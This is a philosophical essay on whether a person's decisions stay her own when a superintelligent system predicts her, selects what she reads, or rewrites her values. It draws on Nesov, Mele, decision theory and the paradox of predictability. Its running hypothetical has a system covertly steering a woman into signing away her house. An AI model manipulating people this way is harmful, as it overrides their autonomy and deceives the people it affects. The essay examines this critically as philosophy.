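# Whether a person's decisions remain their own under manipulation or superintelligent control

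## The question and the answers on offer

Philosophers of action and free will ask what makes a decision a person's own, and when outside influence can make it no longer theirs. Their test cases have long featured hypnotists, neuroscientists and gods. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask the same question about superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task. Such a system might predict what a person will choose, arrange the circumstances that produce the choice, or rewrite the person's mind.

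In one hypothetical case, a woman named Ruth owns a house and does not want to give it up. A system that knows in great detail how she thinks aims to get her to sign the house over to a foundation. It starts by choosing, over several weeks, which articles and letters reach her. She reads about the price of a new roof and a cousin's happy move to a flat, and she sees the foundation's annual report. Everything she reads is true. Out of the thousands of sequences it could send, the system has found one that will lead her to sign. Ruth reads, hesitates, does some sums, persuades herself and signs.

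Now suppose the reading leaves her unmoved. In a second stage, the system alters her values overnight. It replaces her attachment to the house with devotion to the foundation and leaves her memories alone. She wakes up surprised at what she wants. Over breakfast she thinks about it, finds that the wish fits everything else she now cares about, and signs that afternoon.

Is Ruth's decision to sign her own? Many people will probably say yes for the first stage, with some discomfort, and no for the second. The difference is harder to explain, because at both stages she weighs her options and does what she wants, and the system gets the result it planned.

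The overnight stage follows a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which De Marco and Cyr describe in their survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, correctly judges that it fits her values, makes a plan and carries it out. Many readers don't hold Sally responsible, but they do blame the man whose values she received, who had worked at becoming what he is. Ruth's signature wrongs nobody, so it is easier to ask whether the decision is hers without also asking whether she is to blame.

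Manipulation is, roughly, getting a person to choose something by means other than giving them reasons to assess. It is debatable whether showing someone a careful selection of true articles counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* uses "global manipulation" for the radical reprogramming of all or most of someone's mental states, which people typically take to deprive the victim of free will. What the system did to Ruth that night comes close to this, though how close depends on how much of her it changed.

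### Decision, policy, ownership

To decide is to settle what to do by weighing options. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, treats a decision as a mental act in which someone resolves uncertainty about what to do and forms an intention. When Ruth signs a document, she decides before she moves the pen. If a thief gripped her hand and pushed it across the page, the document would be signed without her having decided to sign it.

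A policy is the mapping from every input a person might receive to what they would do in response. Ruth's policy covers the articles she read and any she might have read instead. We can write this policy as a function *f*, where *f*(*x*) is what Ruth does on receiving input *x*. At the first stage, the system keeps *f* fixed and searches for an *x* such that *f*(*x*) = sign. Overnight, it replaces *f* with a different function *g*, which gives "sign" on an ordinary morning with no special reading.

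That contrast is not clear-cut, because someone could list a night of tampering among the possible inputs. In that case *f* never changed, and its value for that input is "sign". Anyone who uses policies to say who Ruth is must therefore also say which events count as inputs to her and which count as damage.

A person owns a decision when it is attributable to her as her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes it hers. Some say it depends on how the decision fits her other desires, some on whether she would have responded to reasons against it, and some on how she acquired her values.

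Owning a decision can be separate from being morally responsible for it, but the two are easily confused because so many of the published cases end in a killing and are used to ask whether the killer is to blame. Ruth might own a decision but not be to blame for its results because she didn't know an important fact. She might also be responsible for a decision that was not hers at the time. If she had ordered the overnight treatment herself, her responsibility for the signature would come from having given that order. De Marco and Cyr call this inherited responsibility derivative.

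John Martin Fischer, a prominent defender of the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism, draws a different distinction, between responsibility and blameworthiness. In the case he considers, neuroscientists push Professor Plum into selfish reasoning just before he decides to kill. Fischer holds that Plum is morally responsible but not blameworthy. Demetriou (2010) quotes this verdict in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* and thinks a compatibilist can do without it. Fischer has also argued that people's unease about such victims is a response to the victims' lack of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. If he is right, calling a manipulated person responsible does not imply that the decision was the person's own.

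The feeling of having chosen is even weaker evidence that a decision is one's own. Robert Kane's phrase "covert non-constraining control" describes someone who does what he wants, but only wants it because a controller arranged that. Ruth feels that she chose at both stages. Her surprise on waking suggests that something happened in the night, but she is surprised only because the system left her memory intact. A more thorough system could edit her memory too, and the decision would hardly be more her own.

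### As much free-will theory as the case needs

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism is the idea that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas if determinism is true, Ruth may sign precisely because she deliberated as she did. Predictability is also separate, because a finite predictor can fail in a deterministic world and can do well with parts of a world that is not deterministic. So neither the system's success with Ruth nor its failure would show whether determinism is true.

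The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions. Compatibilism is the view that free and responsible action is possible even if determinism is true. The same encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes two objections to this view. The first is that people whose actions are determined can never do otherwise than they do. The second is that they are never the ultimate source of their actions, because conditions sufficient for every act were in place before they were born. For Ruth, the second objection matters more. Compatibilists mostly reply that a person can be the source of an action in an everyday sense without being its ultimate source. In this everyday sense, she is the source of picking up a coffee cup but not of her own heartbeat.

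Cases like Ruth's overnight alteration challenge that reply. If she is not free when she signs, and no relevant difference separates her from an ordinary woman whose genes and upbringing fixed her values, then ordinary people in a deterministic world are not free either, and compatibilism is false. A compatibilist can give the hard-line reply, that the manipulated person is free and responsible, or the soft-line reply, that the manipulation has some feature which ordinary determined lives lack.

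### Nesov's two claims

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, applied the puzzle to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* (2024). He argued that a superintelligence running the world would relate to a person's decisions much as physical law already does. It might foresee them or even carry them out without being the one who makes them. One reader replied that this was "formally true as constructed" but not very useful. Whoever controls the context in which Ruth decides can ensure that she decides as they wish, and she then gets little of what she wanted from free will.

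Nesov made two claims in reply in the comments. First, a person's decisions naturally remain theirs, even in the face of superintelligence, so long as they don't start "mindlessly parroting external inputs that dictate your actions". Second, if something strongly manipulates or otherwise overrides a person, that person is in some sense "no longer present", and the outcome does not capture what we ought to mean by that person. Overriding a person here means influencing them so strongly that their own reasoning no longer affects the outcome or has itself been rewritten.

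He holds both, and neither follows from the other. One could accept the first and reject the second by saying that Ruth still exists after her bad night and still owns her decisions. A person who thinks determinism means nobody's decisions are their own would reject the first, but may well agree with the second, that rewriting a brain gets rid of the person it belonged to.

Nesov needs the second claim to defend the first. To refute the first claim, a critic must find someone who is present and decides without parroting, but whose decision is still not their own. The second claim rules out Ruth at breakfast, who otherwise looks like a very good candidate because no one has told her to sign and she has thought it over. If Ruth is no longer present, she did not make the decision to sign, and the first claim survives. Nesov draws this conclusion himself, writing that overpowering manipulation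 "doesn’t contradict decisions usually remaining yours", because the person is not there to make them when it happens.

A critic could object that this makes the first claim true by definition. If he redescribes every apparent loss of ownership as an absence of the owner, no case could count against the claim, and it becomes trivial.

Nesov accepts part of this. He says we must define what would make a decision yours in principle before we can ask whether it remains yours in fact. He draws a comparison with a computer program, whose behavior for every possible input stays the same even if someone feeds it garbage or destroys the machine it was going to run on. He grants that such a definition is "not very useful" for keeping anyone present, but he thinks it helps in stating what we should want from a world that does.

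It is fine to start from a definition, and the charge holds only if the sole sign of Ruth's absence is that her decisions have stopped being hers. If a separate test could in principle find Ruth present even though her decision was not her own, the first claim could be false and so would have content. Nesov looks for such a test in his follow-up, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), where he identifies a person with a collection of possible life histories.

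The word "overridden" gives another basis for the charge. Nesov's first claim appears to commit him to a definite answer about the reading stage, that the signature is Ruth's because nobody has rewritten her and she is not parroting. Plenty of people would deny this. But his 2024 post lists "subtle manipulation or social influence" among the ways of changing a person into something else. If some weeks of well-chosen articles can do that, the second claim also covers the reading stage, and the first covers less. A commenter on the post expected that methods far short of direct brain modification would be enough to guarantee the actions of essentially anyone. If that is right, a great deal depends on where Nesov draws the line, and nobody draws it in the comments.

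### Four verdicts on an overridden person

Another commenter asked Nesov what, specifically, the missing "you" is. Assessing the second claim requires an answer, and one might give at least four about the woman at the breakfast table.

One answer is that the decision is still hers. Harry Frankfurt's theory implies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Frankfurt thinks that acting freely requires only being moved by the desire one wants to be moved by. Ruth wants to give the house away and is content to want that. Frankfurt says explicitly that how autonomous a choice is does not depend on the origin of the conditions that led to it. Many people find this very hard to believe about Sally. Michael McKenna's view is slightly easier to accept. He thinks the victim is fully responsible for what she does after the manipulation, but cannot be responsible, as other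 people can, for the character she acts from. If the decision is Ruth's, Nesov's second claim is wrong about her, and his first claim did not need it as a defence.

Another verdict is that she decides, but the decision is not her own. This is probably what most readers of Sally's story have in mind. Somebody in that kitchen deliberates and forms an intention, so there is a decision, but the values behind it bypassed Ruth's capacity to assess and control what she values. Of the four verdicts, this one is the most damaging to Nesov's position, because his second claim is meant to rule out a case where a person is present and decides, yet the decision is not hers.

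One could also deny that Ruth acts at all. Buckareff argues that Plum exercises no intentional agency, free or unfree, because the path to his decision runs through the intention of another agent with the power to guarantee the result. Demetriou reaches a similar conclusion through a dilemma about an earlier version of the story, in which the neuroscientists produce Plum's every state from moment to moment. Either Plum keeps causal control of his reasoning despite them and is a fair candidate for responsibility, or they take that control from him and undermine his agency too. This view fits Ruth less well, because her manipulator finished its work before she woke and nobody is controlling her at breakfast. Buckareff limits his argument to direct manipulation and leaves aside manipulators who work at a distance in time, so his verdict would suit Ruth better if the system had controlled her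 reasoning until she signed.

The last answer is that the woman who signs has Ruth's body and memories but is someone else, though the decision may be entirely her own. Nesov suggests something similar in his follow-up, where he says that if a human brain is rewritten into something else, the resulting brain's decisions are not legitimate decisions of the original human. De Marco and Cyr note that several philosophers have raised a worry about personal identity in cases like Sally's, while others, including Mele, argue that identity can survive the change.

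Ordinary judgement does not help much in choosing between them. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* describes an experiment in which participants considered Phineas, a man who was extremely kind before an accident and extremely cruel after it. They rated whether the later man was Phineas or not Phineas at all, and the average answer was near the midpoint of the scale. The paper concludes that people feel drawn both ways, but the same average could also result if some participants were sure he was Phineas and others were sure he was not. Ruth's change is also milder, since she has not become cruel.

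"No longer present" could therefore mean that the decision isn't Ruth's own, that she isn't acting, or that somebody else has taken her place. If it means only that the decision isn't her own, Nesov's claim is true merely by definition, as the objection charges. To answer the objection, Nesov has to show that a person in Ruth's position isn't acting or has been replaced by somebody else, without assuming that the decision isn't hers.

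## Predicting a decision and making it

Nesov has an argument for his first claim that does not rely on the second. Suppose the system studying Ruth only predicts what she will do, without sending her articles or interfering with her thinking. In March it works out that she will sign the house over in June, and it stores the result in a file that nobody opens. In June, Ruth thinks the matter through and signs. On Nesov's view, the decision is still hers, and it would be even if the system had needed to simulate her completely to predict it.

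### The comparison with physics

Set out as premises, the reasoning in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* goes roughly like this:

1. Physical processes carry out everything Ruth does and, if determinism is true, the state of the world long before June already settles that she will sign.
2. Ruth still decides whether to sign.
3. So a decision can be Ruth's even though something else carries it out and its result could be known in advance.
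4. A superintelligence that predicts or simulates Ruth stands to her decision as physics does.
5. So predicting or simulating Ruth does not, by itself, take the decision away from her.

In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov calls the two cases "exactly the same free will vs. determinism puzzle". He extends the conclusion to a superintelligence that carries out a person's actions for them, even if the person doesn't know it and the actions happen in no other way.

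Anyone who thinks determinism rules out free decisions will reject premise 2. But that person already believes that Ruth's decision isn't her own because of physics, so the superintelligence can't make it any less hers. Someone who thinks Ruth is free because her decisions are undetermined will doubt that anything could predict them with certainty.

The case for premise 2 goes back to *Thou Art Physics* (2008), a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that both of Nesov's posts link to. Yudkowsky argues that a person is inside physics. He thinks people unknowingly picture "Me" and "Physics" as two separate causes competing to determine the future, so that if physics determines all of it, nothing remains for me to do. Nobody wonders whether a hand picked up a cup or whether it was really the fingers, thumb and palm. He thinks asking whether Ruth or her atoms decided is the same kind of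 mistake, but harder to spot because nobody can visualise atoms making up a person.

Yudkowsky goes further than most compatibilists and suggests calling his position "requiredism". He argues that control requires a world that is deterministic at least in places, because choosing, planning and bringing something about all need enough order for a plan to lead to its result. A follow-up, *Timeless Control*, restates the earlier point as the claim that anything you control is "necessarily controlled by physics".

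This removes one bad reason for thinking that physics leaves Ruth no role in her decisions. It does less to answer the worry that she is not the ultimate source of her actions, since someone can agree that she is part of physics and still have it. One reader complained in a comment that the post neither affirms nor denies free will.

Premise 4 needs separate support, because Yudkowsky's point doesn't carry over to a superintelligence. Physics can't compete with Ruth to determine what happens, because she is part of physics. She isn't part of the superintelligence in that sense, so the two can compete as separate things in the same world.

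### The compiler and the calculator

Nesov supports premise 4 with a comparison to compilers. A compiler translates a programmer's source code into machine code that a processor can run. An optimizing compiler may also do some of the program's work in advance to make it run faster. If the source code multiplies 12 by 30, the compiler may calculate 360 and put that number in the finished program. The compiler has the answer before the program runs, but the answer is 360 because of what the programmer wrote. Nesov notes that the answer still depends on the source code even if someone erases the code.

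He then applies this to people. The proteins and synaptic vesicles in Ruth's brain resemble machine code more than they resemble any sensible description of Ruth, so he suggests treating her body as a "kludgy and imperfect" simulator of her. A superintelligence might simulate her better than her body does, but in his view that would bring it no closer to deciding what she does, because a good simulator reproduces her decisions. If the compiler had put 350 into the finished program, it would have made an error, and nobody would say it had decided that 12 times 30 is 350. Likewise, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* claims that a world running a program must follow the program's decisions, "or else it's computing something else".

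The weak point in the comparison is that a programming language has rules that define what counts as running a program correctly, and nobody has written such rules for Ruth. This hardly matters for the file in the drawer, because the system correctly predicted that she would sign, and it did so by tracking how she thinks.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, gives a more exact version of the same idea. Decision theory studies which option is rational, given one's aims and beliefs. Its best-known puzzle about prediction is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box. In a second box, it puts $1,000,000 if it has predicted that you will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may take the second box alone or both. Causal decision theory, which ranks options by what they will cause, recommends taking both, because the contents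 are already fixed and the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the second alone.

Functional decision theorists recommend taking one box. They treat your choice as the output of a mathematical function, which the predictor has already evaluated to decide how to fill the boxes. Your decision fixes that output, which must be the same wherever anyone computes it. If one calculator multiplies 17 by 6 on Monday and another does so on Friday, both display 102 because they compute the same product, not because Monday's display caused Friday's. On this account, the system's March prediction and Ruth's June decision agree because both come from evaluating the same function.

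Calculators don't decide anything, but evaluating Ruth's function counts as deciding because it involves weighing a house against a foundation. If the system simulated her in full, some weighing took place in March too. A functional decision theorist would say the same decision was computed twice. Someone who thinks of a decision as an event in one particular head would say that a copy of Ruth made one decision in March and Ruth made another in June, but neither would say that the system had decided for her.

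The conclusion doesn't depend on functional decision theory, either. A friend who has known Ruth for thirty years might predict her signature without computing anything like her function, and nobody would say the friend made the decision. Causal decision theorists disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about which boxes to take, but they have no reason to say that the predictor makes the choice.

### An agent that defies its own predictions

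The file stayed shut, but Nesov also considers a case where the superintelligence shows you a formal proof of what you will do, which you can check line by line. Suppose Ruth is holding such a proof that she will sign. If it is correct, she may seem to have nothing left to decide.

Nesov replies that Ruth can decide to disregard the proof and keep the house. If she is disposed to do that, then either the proof contains an error or the situation is merely hypothetical and she will never actually be in it. This argument can sound like a trick. It comes from the chicken rule, a technical device that decision theorists working on idealised agents developed for another purpose.

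An agent comparing its options has to suppose that it takes each of them. If the agent is deterministic, all but one of those suppositions are logically impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call these impossible suppositions counterpossibles and discuss two ways of formalising decisions that involve them, one using graphical models and the other using proof search.

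The chicken rule belongs to the proof-search approach. Vladimir Slepnev explained it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself. UDT, updateless decision theory, is a relative of functional decision theory. Slepnev's agent is a program inside a larger program, its universe, and it has the source code of both. It can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether a formal system *S* proves a given statement. *S* might be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent follows three steps:

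1. For each possible action, check whether *S* proves that the agent will not take it. If *S* does, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff such that *S* proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Nesov had earlier stated it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

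The confusion is a real danger for an agent of this kind. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true for any Y whenever X is false. Suppose that *S* could prove that the agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes. Then *S* could also prove "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing". If the agent found that statement first, it would compare nothing with $1,000 and take both boxes. Because the agent would then not take one box, the statement would be true. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes this problem. It can arise without an adversary, because the agent's own reasoning can supply a proof that is correct only because the agent acted on it.

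The chicken rule removes the trap. Suppose *S* proves that the agent won't take one box. By step 1 the agent then takes one box, so *S* has proved something false. If *S* is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it therefore contains no such proof. For the same reason, it contains no proof that the agent won't take both boxes, and so no proof that the agent *will* take one. The agent never has to act on step 1, but having the rule is what prevents these proofs. *S* can then prove only the sensible payoffs, $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, and the agent takes one box.

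The rule prevents the agent's own theory from proving beforehand what the agent will do, but others can still prove it. Slepnev's post does so, and any reader who assumes that *S* is sound can follow the proof. *S* cannot reproduce the whole proof, which needs slightly stronger assumptions than its own. The agent is still just as determined, and Slepnev describes determinism as "just out of the formal system's reach".

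Oracles don't exist, but Nesov gives a version for agents with limited time. The agent runs its own proof search for a set number of steps, and if it finds a proof that predicts its action, it acts contrary to the prediction. It needs this protection only until it has decided. If the useful proofs about payoffs have length at most *L*, two that conflict about an action's payoff combine into a proof, slightly longer than 2*L*, that the agent won't take that action. The search must therefore run long enough to find proofs of that length.

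Nesov also considers using the trick against other predictors. An agent can work out what a predictor would conclude about it and then do the opposite, but only if it has the ability and computing power to simulate the predictor in enough detail. Ruth cannot simulate a superintelligence, and the chicken rule does not protect her against a prediction that stays in the file.

### Which announcements can come true

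People can adopt a policy similar to a theorem prover's toward predictions they hear about. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) imagines someone who claims to know the laws and initial conditions of the universe and announces what you will do. She invites you to adopt a policy of doing something else. She expects most people to think that they could adopt this policy and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out.

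Suppose Ruth can either sign or keep the house, and the system announces a prediction, *p*, before she decides. Whether the prediction comes true depends on her policy *h*, where *h*(*p*) is what she does on hearing *p*. It comes true exactly when *h*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *h*. With two options, she has only four possible policies.

| Ruth's policy | Hears "sign" | Hears "keep" | Announcements that come true |
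|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | keeps | signs | neither |
| Deferential | signs | keeps | both |
| Set on signing | signs | signs | "sign" |
| Set on keeping | keeps | keeps | "keep" |

A superintelligence can't announce a correct prediction to the contrarian, who does the opposite of whatever it announces. It can easily make a correct prediction in private. If it plans to announce "keep", it writes "sign" in its file. It can also get the result it wants by announcing the opposite, so the contrarian is as easy to steer as the deferential person. Announcements can't steer the two who have made up their minds.

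Nesov's post conflates two of these attitudes. He writes of "deciding to ignore the proof", but also of acting so that the observed situation becomes counterfactual, which requires defying the proof. If Ruth already intends to sign and ignores the announcement "sign", it comes true, and the signature is as much hers as if she had never heard it. Nesov's first claim needs only that the announcement isn't why she signs. If Ruth made a policy of defying announcements, anyone who noticed could control her decision by announcing the opposite of what they wanted.

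He allows an exception for people who defer to external proofs of what they'll do. Such a proof, he says, will be the reason for their behaviour, and "that's no way to live". It is less clear that deferring always means giving up the decision, since people defer to doctors and lawyers for good reasons.

Suppose Owen is contrarian when rested and deferential when tired. His decision is then a function of two inputs, the announcement and his sleep. A predictor that cannot control his sleep will have no correct announcement to make after he has slept well. One that can control it can keep him up until three, announce whichever outcome it prefers, and be right every time. An onlooker who saw only the announcement and the result might think that the announcement alone determined what Owen did.

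A commenter on Nesov's 2024 post described a person as a function of many inputs, one of which is a proof that the person will do A. Even if some combination of inputs produces A, nothing guarantees that the proof will produce it whatever the other inputs are. If a superintelligence arranges those other inputs suitably, showing the proof may look sufficient, but the whole arrangement produces A. The commenter added that people often wrongly believe they can ignore something.

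Another commenter thought that a superintelligence forced to show you a proof would look for one that makes its own prediction come true. It would solve for a proof P that you will act as P predicts when shown P, and then show you P. In the two-option example, this means looking for a fixed point of *h*. The contrarian's *h* has no fixed point, so the commenter can't assume that even a superintelligence would find such a proof.

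For some agents, a proof that they will do something would cause them to do it, as the commenter imagined. One example is a program that signs if *S* proves that it signs, and otherwise keeps the house. From the program's code, *S* can prove that *if* there is a proof that the program signs, then it signs. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if p is provable, then p", it can prove p. So *S* proves that the program signs, and the program therefore signs.

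Ruth probably isn't as simple as that program or as thorough as the pure contrarian. To be safe, she would have to resist the proof in any wording, at any hour and in every condition the system could put her in, because the system needs only one combination that works. The commenters' pessimism about ordinary people seems reasonable, although nobody in the exchange offers evidence for it. When the system does find such a combination, its success may have little to do with her being shown a proof, since a tired person may go along with almost anything.

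Nesov answered that a person's ability to refute a proof of their own behaviour is a central example of something a superintelligence can predict but can't determine. He also fell back on his second claim, about extreme manipulation, but it doesn't help much with Owen, because nobody has rewritten him. Owen has stayed up too late, as he sometimes does anyway, and he responds to the announcement in a way he is disposed to when tired.

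The commenter who described the equation also made the simpler objection that a superintelligence that wanted Ruth to sign would have no reason to show her a proof. It could tell her whatever would get her to sign.

### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers reached much the same structure in a different way. Michael Scriven published "An essential unpredictability in human behaviour" in 1965, and the debate that followed ended without a clear result. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) revived the debate with a cleaner version of the puzzle. In its example, a voter in a referendum will choose 0 or 1. At a specified earlier time, a predictor must write down a number P equal to the vote A. The voter learns P and always chooses the opposite. The prediction is right only if A = P, but the voter's rule makes A = not-P. The predictor therefore has to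 solve P = not-P, which is impossible.

Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism doesn't imply embedded predictability, the ability of something inside the universe to predict everything that happens there. Their predictor fails even with unlimited memory and computing power and perfect information about the initial state of the universe, because a prediction written down inside the universe is itself an event and can become one of the causes of what it was supposed to predict. In their view, determinism does imply external predictability, meaning prediction by an observer outside the universe who never interacts with it.

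One old reply was that a fast enough predictor would succeed, because it could anticipate the voter's reaction, then the voter's reaction to the revised prediction, and so on, until the voter ran out of time. Rummens and Cuypers answer that the predictor then succeeds only by waiting until the voter can no longer respond, which hardly counts as predicting. For example, the system might wait until Ruth is halfway through writing her surname before telling her that she will sign.

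The predictor can know what the vote will be and still be unable to write it down. Suppose everyone knows that it writes 0 by default when it can't find a solution. Then everyone, including the predictor, knows that the vote will be 1. But the predictor can't write 1, because that would produce a vote of 0. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a predictor in this position as having a correct prediction that it can't reveal without making it false. He also warns that keeping the prediction secret may not be enough if the predictor wants to use it, because using it requires interacting with the person. The person might discover the prediction through that interaction, or the interaction could change the facts so that the equations once again have no solution.

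In Scriven's own version, the person has the same information and abilities as the predictor, works out the prediction without being told it, and then defies it. This closely resembles the chicken rule, where the agent checks what its own theory can prove. It is also further from Ruth's situation, because she can't predict her own decisions as well as a superintelligence can.

Scriven took the paradox to show something about human beings. Rummens and Cuypers disagree, because a programmer can easily make a computer print 1 on receiving 0 and 0 on receiving 1, and that computer will defeat every announced prediction of its output. They accept that the limits on prediction are not direct evidence of free agency, and only conjecture that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and argues that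 the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable or on what determinism is.

Whether or not determinism is true, the computer example shows that being able to falsify an announcement isn't enough to make a decision one's own. It isn't necessary either, since if Ruth is set on signing, she makes the announcement true and still decides for herself. Nesov's argument about prediction is better without the proof and the defiance, because it rests on the more modest point that the system's file depends on what Ruth will do.

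### Where the comparison with physics stops

That point holds for predictors of any power, whether they use simulations or files. But it is incomplete once the system uses its prediction to choose what to send Ruth. The prediction still depends on how she would respond, but her response now also depends on a letter that the system picked because of the prediction. Physics has no equivalent of this, because Ruth's decision takes effect through the laws of nature whatever she decides, and those laws don't vary according to which ones would get her to sign. So premise 4 is plausible for a system that only predicts her, but premises 1 to 3 don't help with a system that selects what she sees.

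In a comment under *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov proposed that an agent gains control over an event when it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given an assumption about its own decision. He had in mind two players who each want to be able to reason "if I cooperate, the other will too" without either being able to prove in advance what they will do. By this test, the system that chooses Ruth's reading has control over her signature. It can predict whether she would sign after each letter it might send, but it can't predict whether she will sign until it has chosen a letter.

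Ruth may have control over it as well, and *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* claims that people don't automatically lose influence over their actions when something else gains it. That may be right, but the comparison with physics gives no reason to believe it. A person could accept the whole argument about prediction and still think that Ruth lost control of her decision in the first week of reading.

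## Controlling a choice by choosing what the person sees

In the comments on Nesov's 2024 post, one reader argued against him that anyone who can predict how an outcome depends on its inputs, work backwards from a desired outcome to the inputs that would produce it, and choose those inputs can determine the outcome, within the limits of what the inputs can achieve. The reader thought any remaining disagreement was about which words to use for the mechanism.

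Applied to Ruth's policy *f*, the argument needs at least one input with *f*(*x*) = sign that the system is able to send her.

The same reader compared this to boiling water. Someone who lights a gas stove under a kettle controls whether the water boils, even though they don't know in detail what happens in the water or direct how heat moves between its parts.

The kettle example is a good answer to anyone who thinks the system would have to direct each step of Ruth's reasoning to control her signature. It is a weaker argument that Ruth has lost control, because water has no aims and doesn't weigh reasons. Only one party could have controlled the boiling, so the example can't show whether one party's control removes another's.

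The reader who had called Nesov's view "formally true as constructed" tried to explain what Ruth would lose by distinguishing the proximate cause of an act, the one closest to it, from its ultimate cause. Ruth still thinks the matter through and signs for her own reasons, so the proximate cause of the signature is inside her. But if the system's control of her circumstances never fails, the ultimate cause is the system's aim. He granted that a person in this position still makes decisions and pursues goals, but objected that something else has arranged for those decisions to serve its own goals, which doesn't happen in the "current unoptimized world".

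The system's aim has causes too, and in a deterministic world they go back to long before anyone built the system, so "ultimate" can't mean "earliest" here. The reader must think that an aim is a special place to stop when tracing the causes of a signature. That view needs defending, and a small example helps show what a defender has to explain.

### Three letters out of ten

Suppose the system can send Ruth one of ten letters about her house. She would sign after reading the second, fifth or ninth, and keep the house after any other. Her neighbour Tom, who has the same offer from the foundation, would sign after seven of the ten. Her sister Ada wouldn't sign after any of them.

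| Person | Letters that lead to signing | Signs if the letter is random | Signs if the system wants a signature | Signs if the system wants a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 of 10 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Tom | 7 of 10 | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Ada | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A critic of Nesov will compare Ruth with Tom, who is more willing to move. When the letters are random, Tom is more than twice as likely as Ruth to sign. When the system chooses the letters, that difference disappears. Anyone who knows the system's goal can then predict what will happen to either house, and knowing whose house it is doesn't improve the prediction. It seems strange to call a decision Ruth's own if someone with quite different leanings would have made the same one.

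A defender can answer that Ruth's policy is the same in every column. The system sent her the fifth letter because of how she thinks, and it failed with Ada because of how Ada thinks. Ruth would also have received the fifth letter by chance one time in ten, and she would have read the same words, done the same sums and signed for the same reasons. If the decision is hers in that case, the defender can ask how the sender's purpose, which she never learns about, could make it someone else's.

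Replying to the readers, Nesov emphasised instead that a simulator which considers only what you do on one contrived input fails to observe your behaviour as a whole. In the example, the system gets only one of the ten entries on the list, so it misses Ruth's seven refusals. He is objecting to how little of Ruth the result represents, and a person could make that objection while agreeing that the signature is hers.

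Ada is the defender's best evidence that a person's policy still sets limits, but how many people are like her depends on how many letters there are. If each letter had an independent 30% chance of working on a given person, all ten would fail on about 3% of people. With a thousand letters that each had a 1% chance, all would fail on about one person in 23,000. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If Ada refuses every letter because she promised her mother that she would keep the house, she will have the same reason to refuse an eleventh. But if she refuses one letter because it is badly written and another because she read it with a headache, the system only has to keep looking for one that works.

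### Finding the source of an action

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's 2017 account would explain why the system's aim is a special place to stop. *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, by Tierney and Glick, sets out the account and criticises it. The account belongs to a family of theories called interventionism, which start from the idea that causal relationships are ones somebody could potentially exploit to change things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this idea commonsense. To find out whether *X* causes *Y*, an interventionist imagines changing *X* alone, which is called an intervention, and asks whether *Y* would change.

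An event has many causes by this test, so Deery and Nahmias add a way of ranking them. They say that *X* has a stronger "causal invariance relation" to *Y* than another cause *W* has if two conditions hold:

1. With the background conditions fixed, the link from *X* predicts *Y* under a wider range of interventions on *X* than the link from *W* does under interventions on *W*.
2. The link from *X* predicts *Y* across a wider range of relevant changes in the background conditions than the link from *W* does.

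The causal source of *Y* is the cause with the strongest such relation to it, and two causes can tie. People can be free and responsible in an action only if its causal source is the output of their own decision-making.

Deery and Nahmias illustrate this with two men who each find a wallet containing $500, deliberate, and keep the money. Danny lives in a deterministic world, and nobody planned his life. Manny's life is exactly the same, but a goddess called Diana put together the fertilised egg he grew from so that he would keep the money thirty years later. Each man's decision is a cause of his theft, but either man might have failed to carry it out if a police officer had suddenly appeared. Diana knows enough to have foreseen the officer, and would have made the egg slightly differently so that Manny still kept the money. Her decision therefore predicts Manny's theft across more changes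 in the background than his own decision does, which makes her the source of it. Nothing in Danny's distant past has that relation to his theft, so Danny is the source of his own theft.

Ruth's case has a similar result. Changing either her decision or the system's aim would change whether she signs, so the first condition doesn't distinguish them, but the second does. Suppose she has decided to sign, and her cousin phones to say that the flat is damp. The call might change her mind, but the system's aim would still lead to her signing, because a system that foresaw the call would have sent the ninth letter instead of the fifth. So the system is the source of her signature.

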